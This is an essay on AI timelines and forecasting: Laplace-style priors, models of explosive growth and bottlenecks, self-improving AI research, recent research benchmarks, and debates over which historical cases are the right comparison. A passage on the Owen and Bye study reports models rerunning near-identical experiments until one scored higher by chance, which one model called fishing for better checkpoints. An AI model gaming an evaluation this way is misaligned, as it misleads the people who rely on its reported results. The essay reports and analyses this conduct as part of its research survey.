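| 2060 | 3% | 13% | 25% |
| 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

If we measure effort by research and computing, an ancient starting date hardly changes the forecast, because there were no AI researchers or digital computers before about 1940. Karnofsky points out that even if people have been trying since civilisation began, a large part of all the research and computing will fall in the coming decades. But a late starting date does matter, since counting research only from 2000 raises Davidson's high estimate for 2036 from 15% to 25%.

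### The count in December 2026

Davidson calculated in advance that if nobody had built AGI by 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. His formulas can also be used to estimate the probability for the ten years from December 2026.

Counting years gives a 2.6% chance. Counting research gives 5%, if research has kept growing at 11% a year and continues to. For computing power, his central assumption is that five doublings of the largest training run count as much as one doubling of all research so far. A thousandfold increase then counts as about 33 ordinary years. If the largest run has grown a thousandfold since OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, and does so again by 2036, the chance is about 6%.

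These figures are lower than his originals mainly because the deadline is closer. Over a fixed period of 16 years, the count of years gives 4.2% now, as it did in 2020. That is reassuring about the arithmetic, but it also shows the method's main weakness. The formula counts the years from 2020 to 2026 as six more failures, even though AI improved enormously during that time.

### Attempts that could not have worked

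Few people think researchers in 1957 were as likely to succeed as researchers today. One reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to Davidson's study, doubted that it made sense to speak of a "first trial", let alone to give it a probability that governs every later one, and called the approach "useless".

Davidson agrees that a constant yearly chance is unrealistic. He tried a model in which AGI needs several separate achievements, so early success is nearly impossible and the yearly chance rises for some decades before slowly falling. He kept the chance of success in the first hundred years at about 25%. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements, and to 6.9% with 100. If the early attempts were hopeless, we learn less from their failure, and more of the chance lies in later years. This objection is therefore a reason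 to expect AGI sooner, provided the chance for the whole century stays the same.

The model gives much lower figures if we assume that several unrelated problems are still unsolved. Suppose three remained in 2020, each after 64 years of failed attempts. Laplace's rule gives each a 20% chance of being solved by 2036, so the chance that all three would be solved is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The model would give the same result if there had been 1,000 problems at the start and researchers had already solved 997. But that record would be a very good reason to expect the last three to be solvable, and the methods that solved the others would probably help.

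### What progress adds to the count

Laplace had a similar reservation about his own example. Someone who understands why the sun rises has better evidence than a count of past mornings, and according to *Rule of succession*, Laplace ended the example by saying that the odds of another sunrise are "far greater" for someone who knows more.

For AI, the equivalent is evidence about what systems can do and how fast they are improving. Davidson left this evidence out to give people a starting point to which they could add it, and he accepted that some would consider it the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought it made AGI less likely in the next few years, because systems were then far from matching people at running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research.

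Over longer periods, more detailed evidence already pointed to earlier dates. Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* compares Davidson's figures with two others. A survey of AI researchers implied about a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100. An estimate based on the cost of training a model as large as a human brain gave more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and 80% by 2100. Both figures for 2100 are at least three times Davidson's. Surveys and brain comparisons have their own weaknesses, but they at least use information about what changed between 1957 and 2021.

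### What counts as "not yet"

All of these calculations depend on whether AI has succeeded, which has become harder to judge clearly. AI models now prove major theorems and write most of the code at the leading laboratories. If the goal set in 1956 had been to prove major theorems, it would have been met after about seventy years, close to the 75-year median for Davidson's 11 technologies.

By his definition the answer is still no, because "virtually any cognitive task" includes running a company as well as writing its software. The test for transformative AI is different because it depends on AI's effect on the world. The world economy is still growing at about 3% a year, so AI has not yet had an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The AI in Karnofsky's forecasts, which automates research, might arrive before AI can do every other job, and measurements of AI doing research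 are the best guide to how close it is.

Davidson acknowledged that his judgments were too rough to separate slightly easier goals from slightly harder ones. That mattered little when all of them were far away. Now that AI has reached some of them, a sceptic who expects the rest to take centuries needs to explain why the remaining tasks are so much harder than the ones already done. The fact that seventy years of work haven't achieved them doesn't explain this.

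## Whether AI can bring back the conditions for accelerating growth

The long record of accelerating growth is a guide to AI's effects only if AI can contribute ideas, as extra people once did. For most of history, more output led to more people, whose ideas raised output again, until families became smaller in the late nineteenth century. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that AI could restore this loop. People no longer use extra output to raise more children, but they could use it to build more AI systems, and if those systems had ideas, growth could speed up again.

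Davidson tested a colleague's forecast of about an 80% chance that AI would raise world growth to 20% or 30% a year by 2100. The forecast would have to be wrong if economics showed that growth would stay near 3%. He found nothing that ruled the forecast out, and concluded that explosive growth and stagnation were both plausible this century. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), he put the chance of explosive growth at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

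Most economists would have given a much lower figure. In the best survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But the organisers showed them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000 and did not mention advanced AI. The experts also rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10.

### How much work AI would have to do

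Erdil and Besiroglu start from a simple model:

output = A × K^β

Here A is the level of technology, K is everything that investment can add to, and β is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by 1%. Investment can also improve technology, but with diminishing returns. If ideas get harder to find as fast as Bloom and colleagues estimated, 1% more research eventually improves technology by about 0.32%. Growth speeds up if

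β + 0.32 > 1

At present β is about 0.3, because investment adds machines but not workers, and workers earn about 70% of all income. Doubling both machines and research multiplies output by 2^0.62, or about 1.5, which is too little to pay for another doubling. If AI could do all human work, investment would add workers too, and β would be close to 1. The same doubling would then multiply output by about 2.5, which is more than enough to pay for the next one.

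The break-even value of β is 0.68. In this model, β would reach that value once AI had taken over slightly more than half of human work, provided that the remaining work didn't limit production.

The effect also depends on which work AI automates. If it automates production alone, β is 1, and the economy can grow as fast as machines can build more machines, even with no new ideas. If it automates research alone, β stays at 0.3 and the sum stays at 0.62. Reviewing such models, Trammell and Korinek likewise find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough on its own. An AI that only does research may therefore have to invent machines that can do the rest of the work before the economy takes off.

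Accelerating growth could still be far slower than 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how cheap AI workers would have to be to reach that rate with no improvement in technology:

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people invest. At 2023 prices, enough hardware to match their best guess of the human brain's computing power cost about $15,000, so investing 20% of output would be enough. Many countries already do that. But if the brain does ten times as much computing, people would have to invest everything they produce. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, which would close that gap in about eight years.

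The calculation leaves out the cost of robots. An industrial welding robot cost about $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, the required investment would rise from 20% to 83% of output. Prices would probably fall as factories made more robots, but this kind of growth explosion depends on cheap robots as well as cheap computing.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

*Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher Thorstad (2022), illustrates bottlenecks with an algorithm. If we can speed up nine-tenths of its processes but not the rest, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Economic growth could be limited in the same way if AI does most tasks but not all.

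Erdil and Besiroglu's model gives a limit of this kind. Suppose AI makes the tasks it can do almost free, and all other resources move to the remaining share of tasks, f. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is 0, the economy needs every task in a fixed proportion. Estimates of how easily machines replace workers in the United States range from 0.45 to 0.87.

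| Share of tasks AI can't do | Growth in output, σ = 0 | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 2.8-fold | 4-fold |
| 25% | 4-fold | 8-fold | 16-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 32-fold | 100-fold |
| 1% | 100-fold | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |

Thorstad's algorithm is the case where f is 10% and σ is 0. Even in that case, the economy would become ten times as large, and growth would be explosive if this took less than nine years. But the model assumes an almost unlimited supply of AI labour. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could imitate at most 100 million workers, and they consider this argument weaker than their others.

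Slow automation is a more serious obstacle. If output rises 10,000-fold evenly over 80 years, it grows only 12% a year, compared with 30% if the rise takes 35 years. Erdil and Besiroglu think automation could plausibly take 30 to 40 years at most. They also expect growth to be fastest near the end, because automating the last few tasks removes the last bottlenecks. Even 12% a year would be about four times today's rate, and AI that produced such growth could easily meet the definition of transformative AI.

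Physical work may be the hardest to automate. According to Moravec's paradox, reasoning is often easier for computers than the movement and perception that come naturally to people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes an economy in which essential physical tasks keep people employed after AI has mastered mental work. If computing power is unlimited, this outcome requires at least one essential physical task that no amount of computing can automate. That is a strong assumption, since human bodies already do all of these tasks. If computing power is limited, it is enough for one such task to need a very large amount of it to automate.

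Economists still disagree about how much bottlenecks will limit growth from AI. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas, but tasks that improve slowly still restrain growth. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulate an economy in which fully automating software research and only 5% of other research leads to infinite growth within six years. Advances in one field help others, and higher output pays for more research. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent infinite growth if automation advances fast enough. The two sides mainly disagree about whether it will, so the simulation can't settle the argument.

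### Harder discoveries and limited resources

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. He argues that the difficulty of making further discoveries comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't remove it.

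The 0.32 in Erdil and Besiroglu's model already allows for ideas getting harder to find. The output of new ideas can keep growing if each advance funds enough additional research. But their figure is based on past data, and Thorstad is right that even a modest decline in research productivity adds up over many rounds of improvement.

Thorstad also argues that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. He attacks the claim that machines will improve themselves until they surpass us by as much as we surpass mice. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, and he sets aside weaker economic claims, which he says "merit serious consideration". Transformative AI requires only cheap and plentiful workers of roughly human ability, so someone can accept his whole case and still expect an economic revolution.

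More AI researchers would also need chips for their experiments. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs. If experiments are the constraint, a million extra researchers would mostly wait for computing time. They could reduce the wait by choosing better experiments, but nobody has reliably measured how far good judgment can replace computing power. High-quality training data could also run short, although one study suggests that most improvements in algorithms also let a model learn more from the same data.

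Energy and land are less of an obstacle in the near term. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use, and that cities and other buildings cover about 1.5% of habitable land. If energy and land use rose in step with output, growth of 30% a year would use up the land in about 16 years and the sunlight in about 26. The practical limits would come sooner, because nobody would want to use all of either, but greater efficiency would delay them.

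Erdil and Besiroglu also use history to estimate the chance of an obstacle that nobody has thought of. Growth rates have risen about 30-fold since the start of farming, and one obstacle, slower population growth, has stopped the acceleration in that time. Given this record, a version of Laplace's rule puts the chance of another obstacle appearing before growth rates rise tenfold at 40%. They lower the figure because present returns to investment look more than high enough for growth to accelerate, but one case is very little evidence in either direction.

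Governments could deliberately slow AI. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth because the countries that held back would lose so much. They cite England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Smugglers got both out of the country, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s. Large computing centres are much harder to smuggle than loom blueprints, so restrictions on AI might work better at first, though less well as training becomes cheaper.

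### Whether AI research can speed itself up

AI research might accelerate before the rest of the economy does. The basic condition is that each improvement in AI must help researchers enough to produce a larger improvement next time. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write the strength of this loop as

return to research × effect of AI's ability on research × effect of better algorithms on AI's ability

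If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even without more people or computing power. The measure of ability here is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. To reach that threshold, a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The rough estimate since the launch of coding agents is 9% per point, although the effect has been growing.

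These figures imply a loop strength of about 0.6. A loop that weak can't sustain itself, but it can still amplify progress from other sources. If its strength stayed constant, algorithms would eventually improve about 2.5 times as fast as they would without the loop (1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5).

An acceleration could also be brief or narrow. For example, if the code that runs on AI chips already achieves half of the best possible speed, AI can at most double it. AI might also become much better at improving algorithms without getting better at most other jobs, which would accelerate research but not the economy.

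*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency gains to population growth. If each AI researcher needs half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many. If the number of AI researchers stayed fixed, making them smarter would not sustain the acceleration. Any essential task that only people can do would eventually limit the acceleration too.

AI could create two more feedback loops by designing better chips and helping factories make more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a 50% chance that better software alone would sustain accelerating progress, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for producing more chips. These are subjective estimates, and they apply only once AI has automated AI research.

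### What AI adds to research now

Choosing experiments is one of the tasks that could continue to require people. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models on this task with eight AI research problems. Each model decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent always did the programming. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one advanced AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the standard.

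Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% range 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

Final scores, however, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. Scores probably improve slowly towards the end of an attempt, so a model that does slightly better overall can reach the expert's final score many hours earlier. A threefold rise in efficiency may therefore mean only a modestly better result.

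Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 submissions by models, and none contained a truly new component. The experts' submissions didn't either, so the result is better evidence about what someone can invent in 40 hours of computing than about a gap between people and AI. The problems also came with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the models' efficiency fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

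Inventing a new method is harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each to find a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% if you ignore how much its technique slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 found nothing that improved performance. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

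Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training did better but still fell short of its results, so carrying out a good idea was also difficult. The standard was high, because a published success is the best of many attempts by many researchers. But AI would have to produce such successes regularly to take over research.

It is less clear which step of research AI does worst. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with the papers that human researchers went on to publish. AI was better at finding the general directions they took than at turning these into concrete approaches. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found almost the opposite in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to choose better questions. The test in *IdeaTaste* is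 also questionable, since a better researcher might do something different from what people do next.

Laboratory work also remains difficult for AI. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real biology projects and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best agents met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the scientists' actual decisions. One-sentence hints helped, which suggests that the agents often had the knowledge but didn't use it.

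Progress has been very fast in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof and AI can make many attempts without waiting for an experiment. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. In most sciences, faster thinking leaves more ideas waiting to be tested. Codreanu and colleagues (September 2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk.

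### Growth so far, and the forecasts

World economic growth has not accelerated and is still about 3% a year. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI and found that the best models scored 65% on average. They note that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores.

A real speed-up in research would hardly show in growth figures at this stage. A scientist who saves seven hours in a 40-hour week is about 20% more productive. If every researcher gained that much, productivity growth of 1% a year would rise to about 1.2%, a change too small to notice among ordinary booms and slumps. We can therefore rule out an economic explosion already under way, but not a feedback loop that is gaining strength.

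In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu thought the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 were about even. More recent forecasts cover much shorter periods. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its rapid progress in mathematics.

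Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published the same month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

These forecasts measure slightly different things, but their main dates are only about ten years apart. The disagreement comes from inside views about how quickly AI will master the remaining tasks and how much of its success in mathematics will carry over to other work. We can't use the history of growth before 1900 to determine which forecast is right.

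Small changes in assumptions can also move the dates. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate of AI's improving judgment into an existing forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the same estimate makes the loop self-sustaining in most cases if AI runs the whole laboratory. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the loop sustains itself only under favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments take up more than about 30% of spending.

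### Measurements that would settle it

Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on weak data and that experiments are the best way to improve it. METR, an organisation that tests AI's abilities, reports a small experiment of this kind in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to speed up a training program. Those with Fable 5 needed 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Repeating such trials with each new model, on many tasks and with some participants using no AI, would show whether the 9% gain per point is approaching 15%.

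AI companies hold most of the other evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how much the company's researchers use agents, how many experiments they run and how many lines of code they change. These measures are useful, but a laboratory can run twice as many experiments without learning twice as much.

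Researchers also need to know which tasks still depend on people. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI has automated each one. If the last few tasks keep low ratings for years while the others reach the highest rating, that would support the bottleneck argument. However, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that good tests are becoming harder to design.

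Trammell and Korinek expect faster economic growth and a falling share of income going to workers if machines take over production. If both appeared while robots and AI systems multiplied, it would be hard to defend the view that growth will stay steady. If AI research instead sped itself up for a decade while the world economy kept growing at 3% a year, the people who expect bottlenecks would have been right.

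## Which past cases are the right comparison

A forecaster who wants to use history has to decide which past cases resemble the arrival of transformative AI. People in this debate have used at least five sets of cases, or reference classes, which lead to very different forecasts.

| Reference class | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|
| All centuries | Any given century has at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important one |
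| Growth modes | A much faster mode may well begin, at a date anywhere from "already overdue" to 2239 |
| The last 200 years of growth | The world economy will grow by about 2.5% a year or less, with or without AI |
| Ambitious technologies | AGI has about a 3% chance of arriving in the next 10 years and 21% in the next 100 |
| Past predictions of AI | Today's predictions are probably too early, as the first ones were |

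Some of these forecasts are compatible because they answer different questions. For example, AGI could arrive this century without making this the most important century. But comparing past growth modes leads to the opposite conclusion about the economy from extrapolating the last 200 years of growth, even though both methods use the same historical record.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on earlier transitions

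In 2005, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list about whether past cases could help predict when AI would arrive. In the thread *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky wrote that no past situation was similar enough to give an outside view. Hanson replied that even a supposedly unique event could be compared with all the other events that people had predicted and called unique. Yudkowsky objected that nobody keeps a list of such cases, so people would have to collect them from memory and would remember the successes or the failures depending on what they wanted to prove. For him, a real outside view meant finding out "what happened the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing".

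In June 2008, *Outside View of Singularity* (Hanson, 2008) treated the next great change as another in the series of growth modes and used the series to predict who would benefit. Hanson thought that the pioneers of each transition had gained a smaller advantage over everyone else than the pioneers of the previous one, because people had become better at sharing information and more dependent on each other. For example, Britain started the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe. He therefore expected only moderate inequality next time, and "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". He also told readers to expect excuses for treating the next transition as an exception.

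Yudkowsky answered the next day with a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain* (Yudkowsky, 2008). In it, Plato argues that the living come from the dead as waking people come from sleeping ones, so souls must survive in Hades. His opponent says that life might equally resemble a candle, which burns out and does not relight. Each could call his comparison obvious, but neither could test it. Kahneman's textbook was a better subject for an outside view because many other teams had done the same kind of work and run into the same kinds of delay. Where the causes differ, Yudkowsky thought it better to argue about the causes, since people can at least test claims about those. One reader compared Hanson's method to forecasting the next Miss World's shoe size from the ever smaller feet of the last four winners.

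Hanson replied that he had only meant outside views to get as much attention as inside views, not to win every time. He also denied that the similarities he had drawn were superficial. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (Hanson, 2008), he pointed out that a hammer and a mask may have similar colours and textures, which matters to someone choosing what to hang on a wall but doesn't affect how hard they are to carry around.

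Yudkowsky's preference for reasoning from causes sometimes misled him. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he mocked researchers who expected neural networks to think because they resembled the brain, and wrote that nobody would design an AI without being able to explain how its algorithm would produce intelligence. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and the people who build them still can't fully explain how they work.

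By 2010 Yudkowsky was calling the dispute "reference class tennis". In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010), he showed how easily he could play it himself by grouping self-improving AI with the origin of life and the first human inventions. That class implies that anyone who expects things to continue roughly as before will look foolish. He didn't ask readers to accept this grouping, and said he would rather use causal reasoning to make weak, vague predictions.

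Hanson seems right that similarity depends on the question. Farming and industry are good evidence that growth rates can jump, whatever caused the jumps. But his forecast that the economy will double every week or two requires the next jump to be about as large as earlier ones, and his forecast about inequality requires AI to spread much as industry did. Industrial techniques spread through people who learned them, while a company can keep its software on its own computers and run a million copies. So the causes matter for those two forecasts, and Yudkowsky's objection is strong.

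### What people mean by an outside view

In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people used the term "outside view" so broadly that it did more harm than good. It originally meant looking up how a reference class of similar cases had turned out. He had also heard people use it for extending a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to experts, starting from an intuitive prior, and doubting a claim because it sounded weird. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. One model of AI timelines appeared on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views.

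His main complaint was that all these methods get credit for experiments that tested only one of them. He wanted people to drop both terms and name the method they were using. A commenter thought it would be enough to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are several. Yudkowsky suggested the rule that a forecaster is drawing an analogy if the new case differs from the examples more than the examples differ from each other.

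Kokotajlo's labels help sort the five classes in the table. Counting centuries gives a prior, the last 200 years of growth are a trend, and the growth modes are closer to an analogy. Only the ambitious technologies and the past predictions of AI are collections of separate cases with known outcomes, and people mostly use those predictions to justify a rough correction for bias. Any of these can be a sensible way to reason, but Kahneman's evidence about project teams supports some of them better than others.

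In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman also warned against drawing a sharp distinction between inside and outside views. He calls his own model an outside view, but he took its equation from a theory of what causes growth, which is the kind of reasoning people usually call an inside view. In his paper, he says that an outside view need not dominate, and that forecasters often learn most from the friction between several perspectives. Hanson, replying to Yudkowsky in 2010, described the two views as ends of a continuum.

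### The record of failed predictions

Sceptics often say that people have been predicting AI's imminent arrival since the 1950s. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016) checks this claim against the original sources. It places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, and some predictions from that time were as bad as their reputation. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years for a computer to beat the champion. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would transform science in about 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years.

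Other famous examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some manual jobs, some problem-solving and work with customers. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it, and the article contains at least one clear error, calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

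A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a better idea of ordinary opinion. About 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. So nearly three-quarters correctly expected it to take more than 20 years.

After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. Only three of the forecasts Muehlhauser examined date from between 1971 and 1992, and two of those came from the same roboticist. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that did narrow jobs such as configuring orders for computers. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn one another against exaggeration. Karnofsky concludes that there was only one period of excessive optimism about human-level AI.

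The collection's 65 forecasts also amount to far fewer than 65 independent tests. Forty-six of them came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, or one series of interviews, and people who talk to each other tend to share mistakes.

More recent forecasts have placed AI milestones both too late and too early. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares experts' predictions with what happened. The experts expected AI to write simple Python sorting programs in 2026, but it did so in 2021. They expected it to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but it had not done so when the article appeared.

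Even a long run of false alarms would not be a reason to expect AI late. If a smoke alarm goes off every day, its owner learns nothing from hearing it again, but a fire is no less likely than before. In the same way, the failures of the 1960s are a good reason to give little weight to a researcher's enthusiasm, and someone who does so must then estimate the date from other evidence. (The years of work without success are separate evidence, which Laplace's rule already counts.)

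The early optimists failed even though they considered the outside view. *AI prediction case study 1* classifies the forecast behind the 1956 Dartmouth project as a plan based on expert judgement and the outside view. The best early criticism came from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who in 1965 examined the methods researchers were using and argued that those methods would not be enough. Muehlhauser finds Dreyfus's report impressive in hindsight but isn't sure he would have believed it at the time.

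A broader objection is that people in every age have thought their own time decisive. One participant in the 2010 debate put AI in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world", and gave that class a success rate of zero. Karnofsky grants that most people who say their cause has enormous stakes must be wrong, and asks readers to judge whether the arguments about AI are better. That is reasonable advice, but most earlier believers would also have said their own arguments were better.

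This class has many more cases than the failed predictions of AI, but its cases have much less in common. It also contains only changes that somebody predicted. Roodman notes that hardly anyone foresaw the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so it leaves out the two clearest examples of a new world that did arrive. The class is good evidence that people are bad at predicting such changes, but it is little help in estimating how often the changes happen.

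### When base rates help

The experiments that Yudkowsky describes are favorable cases for using base rates. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is when they said they usually finished similar work. In another study, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who just gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so detailed planning made the forecasts less accurate. These were familiar tasks that the same people had done many times, and the outcomes were known within weeks.

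Researchers have since found base rates useful in managing large projects and forecasting current affairs. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 forecasting questions about AI from the website Metaculus, with horizons from six months to a little over six years. Some studies cover longer horizons, such as Muehlhauser's (2016) *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, which examines forecasts made about three decades ahead in a famous 1967 book.

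None of this work tests forecasts over centuries, or forecasts of an event with no close precedent. Roodman, defending the outside view, says it can reduce our ignorance about the future, or "at least, the immediate future". Modellers can fit a curve to old data and check it against later centuries, as he and Hanson did, but they already know what happened in those centuries when they choose the curve. Yudkowsky's alternative, rough causal reasoning, has no better record, and one reader strongly doubted that it does much better than chance on unfamiliar events.

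### Different readings of technological history

Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that people disagree about AI largely because they read the history of technology differently. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who don't. The two camps differ on whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how much history a forecaster should use, and whether technological progress will accelerate, hold steady or stall. Fisher and Severini think none of these questions has a scientific answer.

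The long dispute between Kurzweil and Modis fits this account well. They largely share their data, but Kurzweil sees an exponential curve where Modis sees the middle of an S-curve. Kurzweil has said that they disagree only about how soon the curves level off. Either reading can mislead. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to American internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population, though he called the figure notional. About 92% of Americans now use the internet.

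On the other side, the historian Henry Adams noticed in the early 1900s that coal production kept doubling. He extended the pattern to technology and then to thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Nothing like that happened by 2025, or by Panov's date of 2004, and world population fell far behind von Foerster's curve well before the curve was due to reach infinity in November 2026. Predictions from accelerating curves are thus a reference class of their own, which counts against the long view, though the class is small and the predictions all contain much the same mistake.

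Fisher and Severini go too far when they say that anyone who expects AGI soon must show that history follows a constant process and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Someone could expect AGI soon because of what current systems can do, without any opinion about long-run history. Some of the disagreement is also about things we can measure, such as whether AI is making AI research faster. But their account explains why Roodman and the economists who expect steady growth can't settle their argument by looking at output figures, since each side has already decided how many centuries of data to use.

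They also point out that forecasts of AI can affect the outcome. Companies and governments that believe AGI is inevitable will race to build it first, which could bring it sooner, whereas nobody invented farming in response to a forecast.

### Testing a reference class

It helps to choose the comparison class before working out what it implies. A forecaster can write down the rule for including cases in advance, or use a list that someone else compiled for another purpose. If it is too late for that, the next best option is to try every plausible class and report the full range of answers. Davidson did something like this when he compared AGI with four different groups, though his list of ambitious technologies included only successes.

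The number of independent cases matters too. In *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, Holtz objects that two transitions in all of human history are too few to establish a series. Ege Erdil replied that we can't assume the present growth rate will last forever either, so any forecast needs some model. Erdil is right, but a model based on two cases should give a very wide range of dates. The last 200 years provide 200 annual growth figures, but only one unfinished case of how long steady growth lasts. There have been many centuries, but nobody knows which was the most important, so there are no outcomes to count.

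It is hardest to check whether the cases share a cause with the present one. A commenter on *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* put this in terms of exchangeability, meaning that we could swap the cases without changing what we expect of each. Christmas shopping in two different years comes close to meeting this standard, but the inventions of farming and AI do not. The ambitious technologies meet it fairly well, since researchers worked for years toward a difficult goal in each case, as they have with AI. The predictions of the 1960s concern the right goal, but the people who made them relied on methods the field has mostly abandoned.

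The last 200 years of economic growth are a good guide to the next few decades if people keep doing most of the work. People did nearly all the research and most other work in that period, so the number of people limited how fast the economy could grow. Using this record to predict that AI won't speed up growth therefore assumes that AI won't take over that work, which is the point in dispute.
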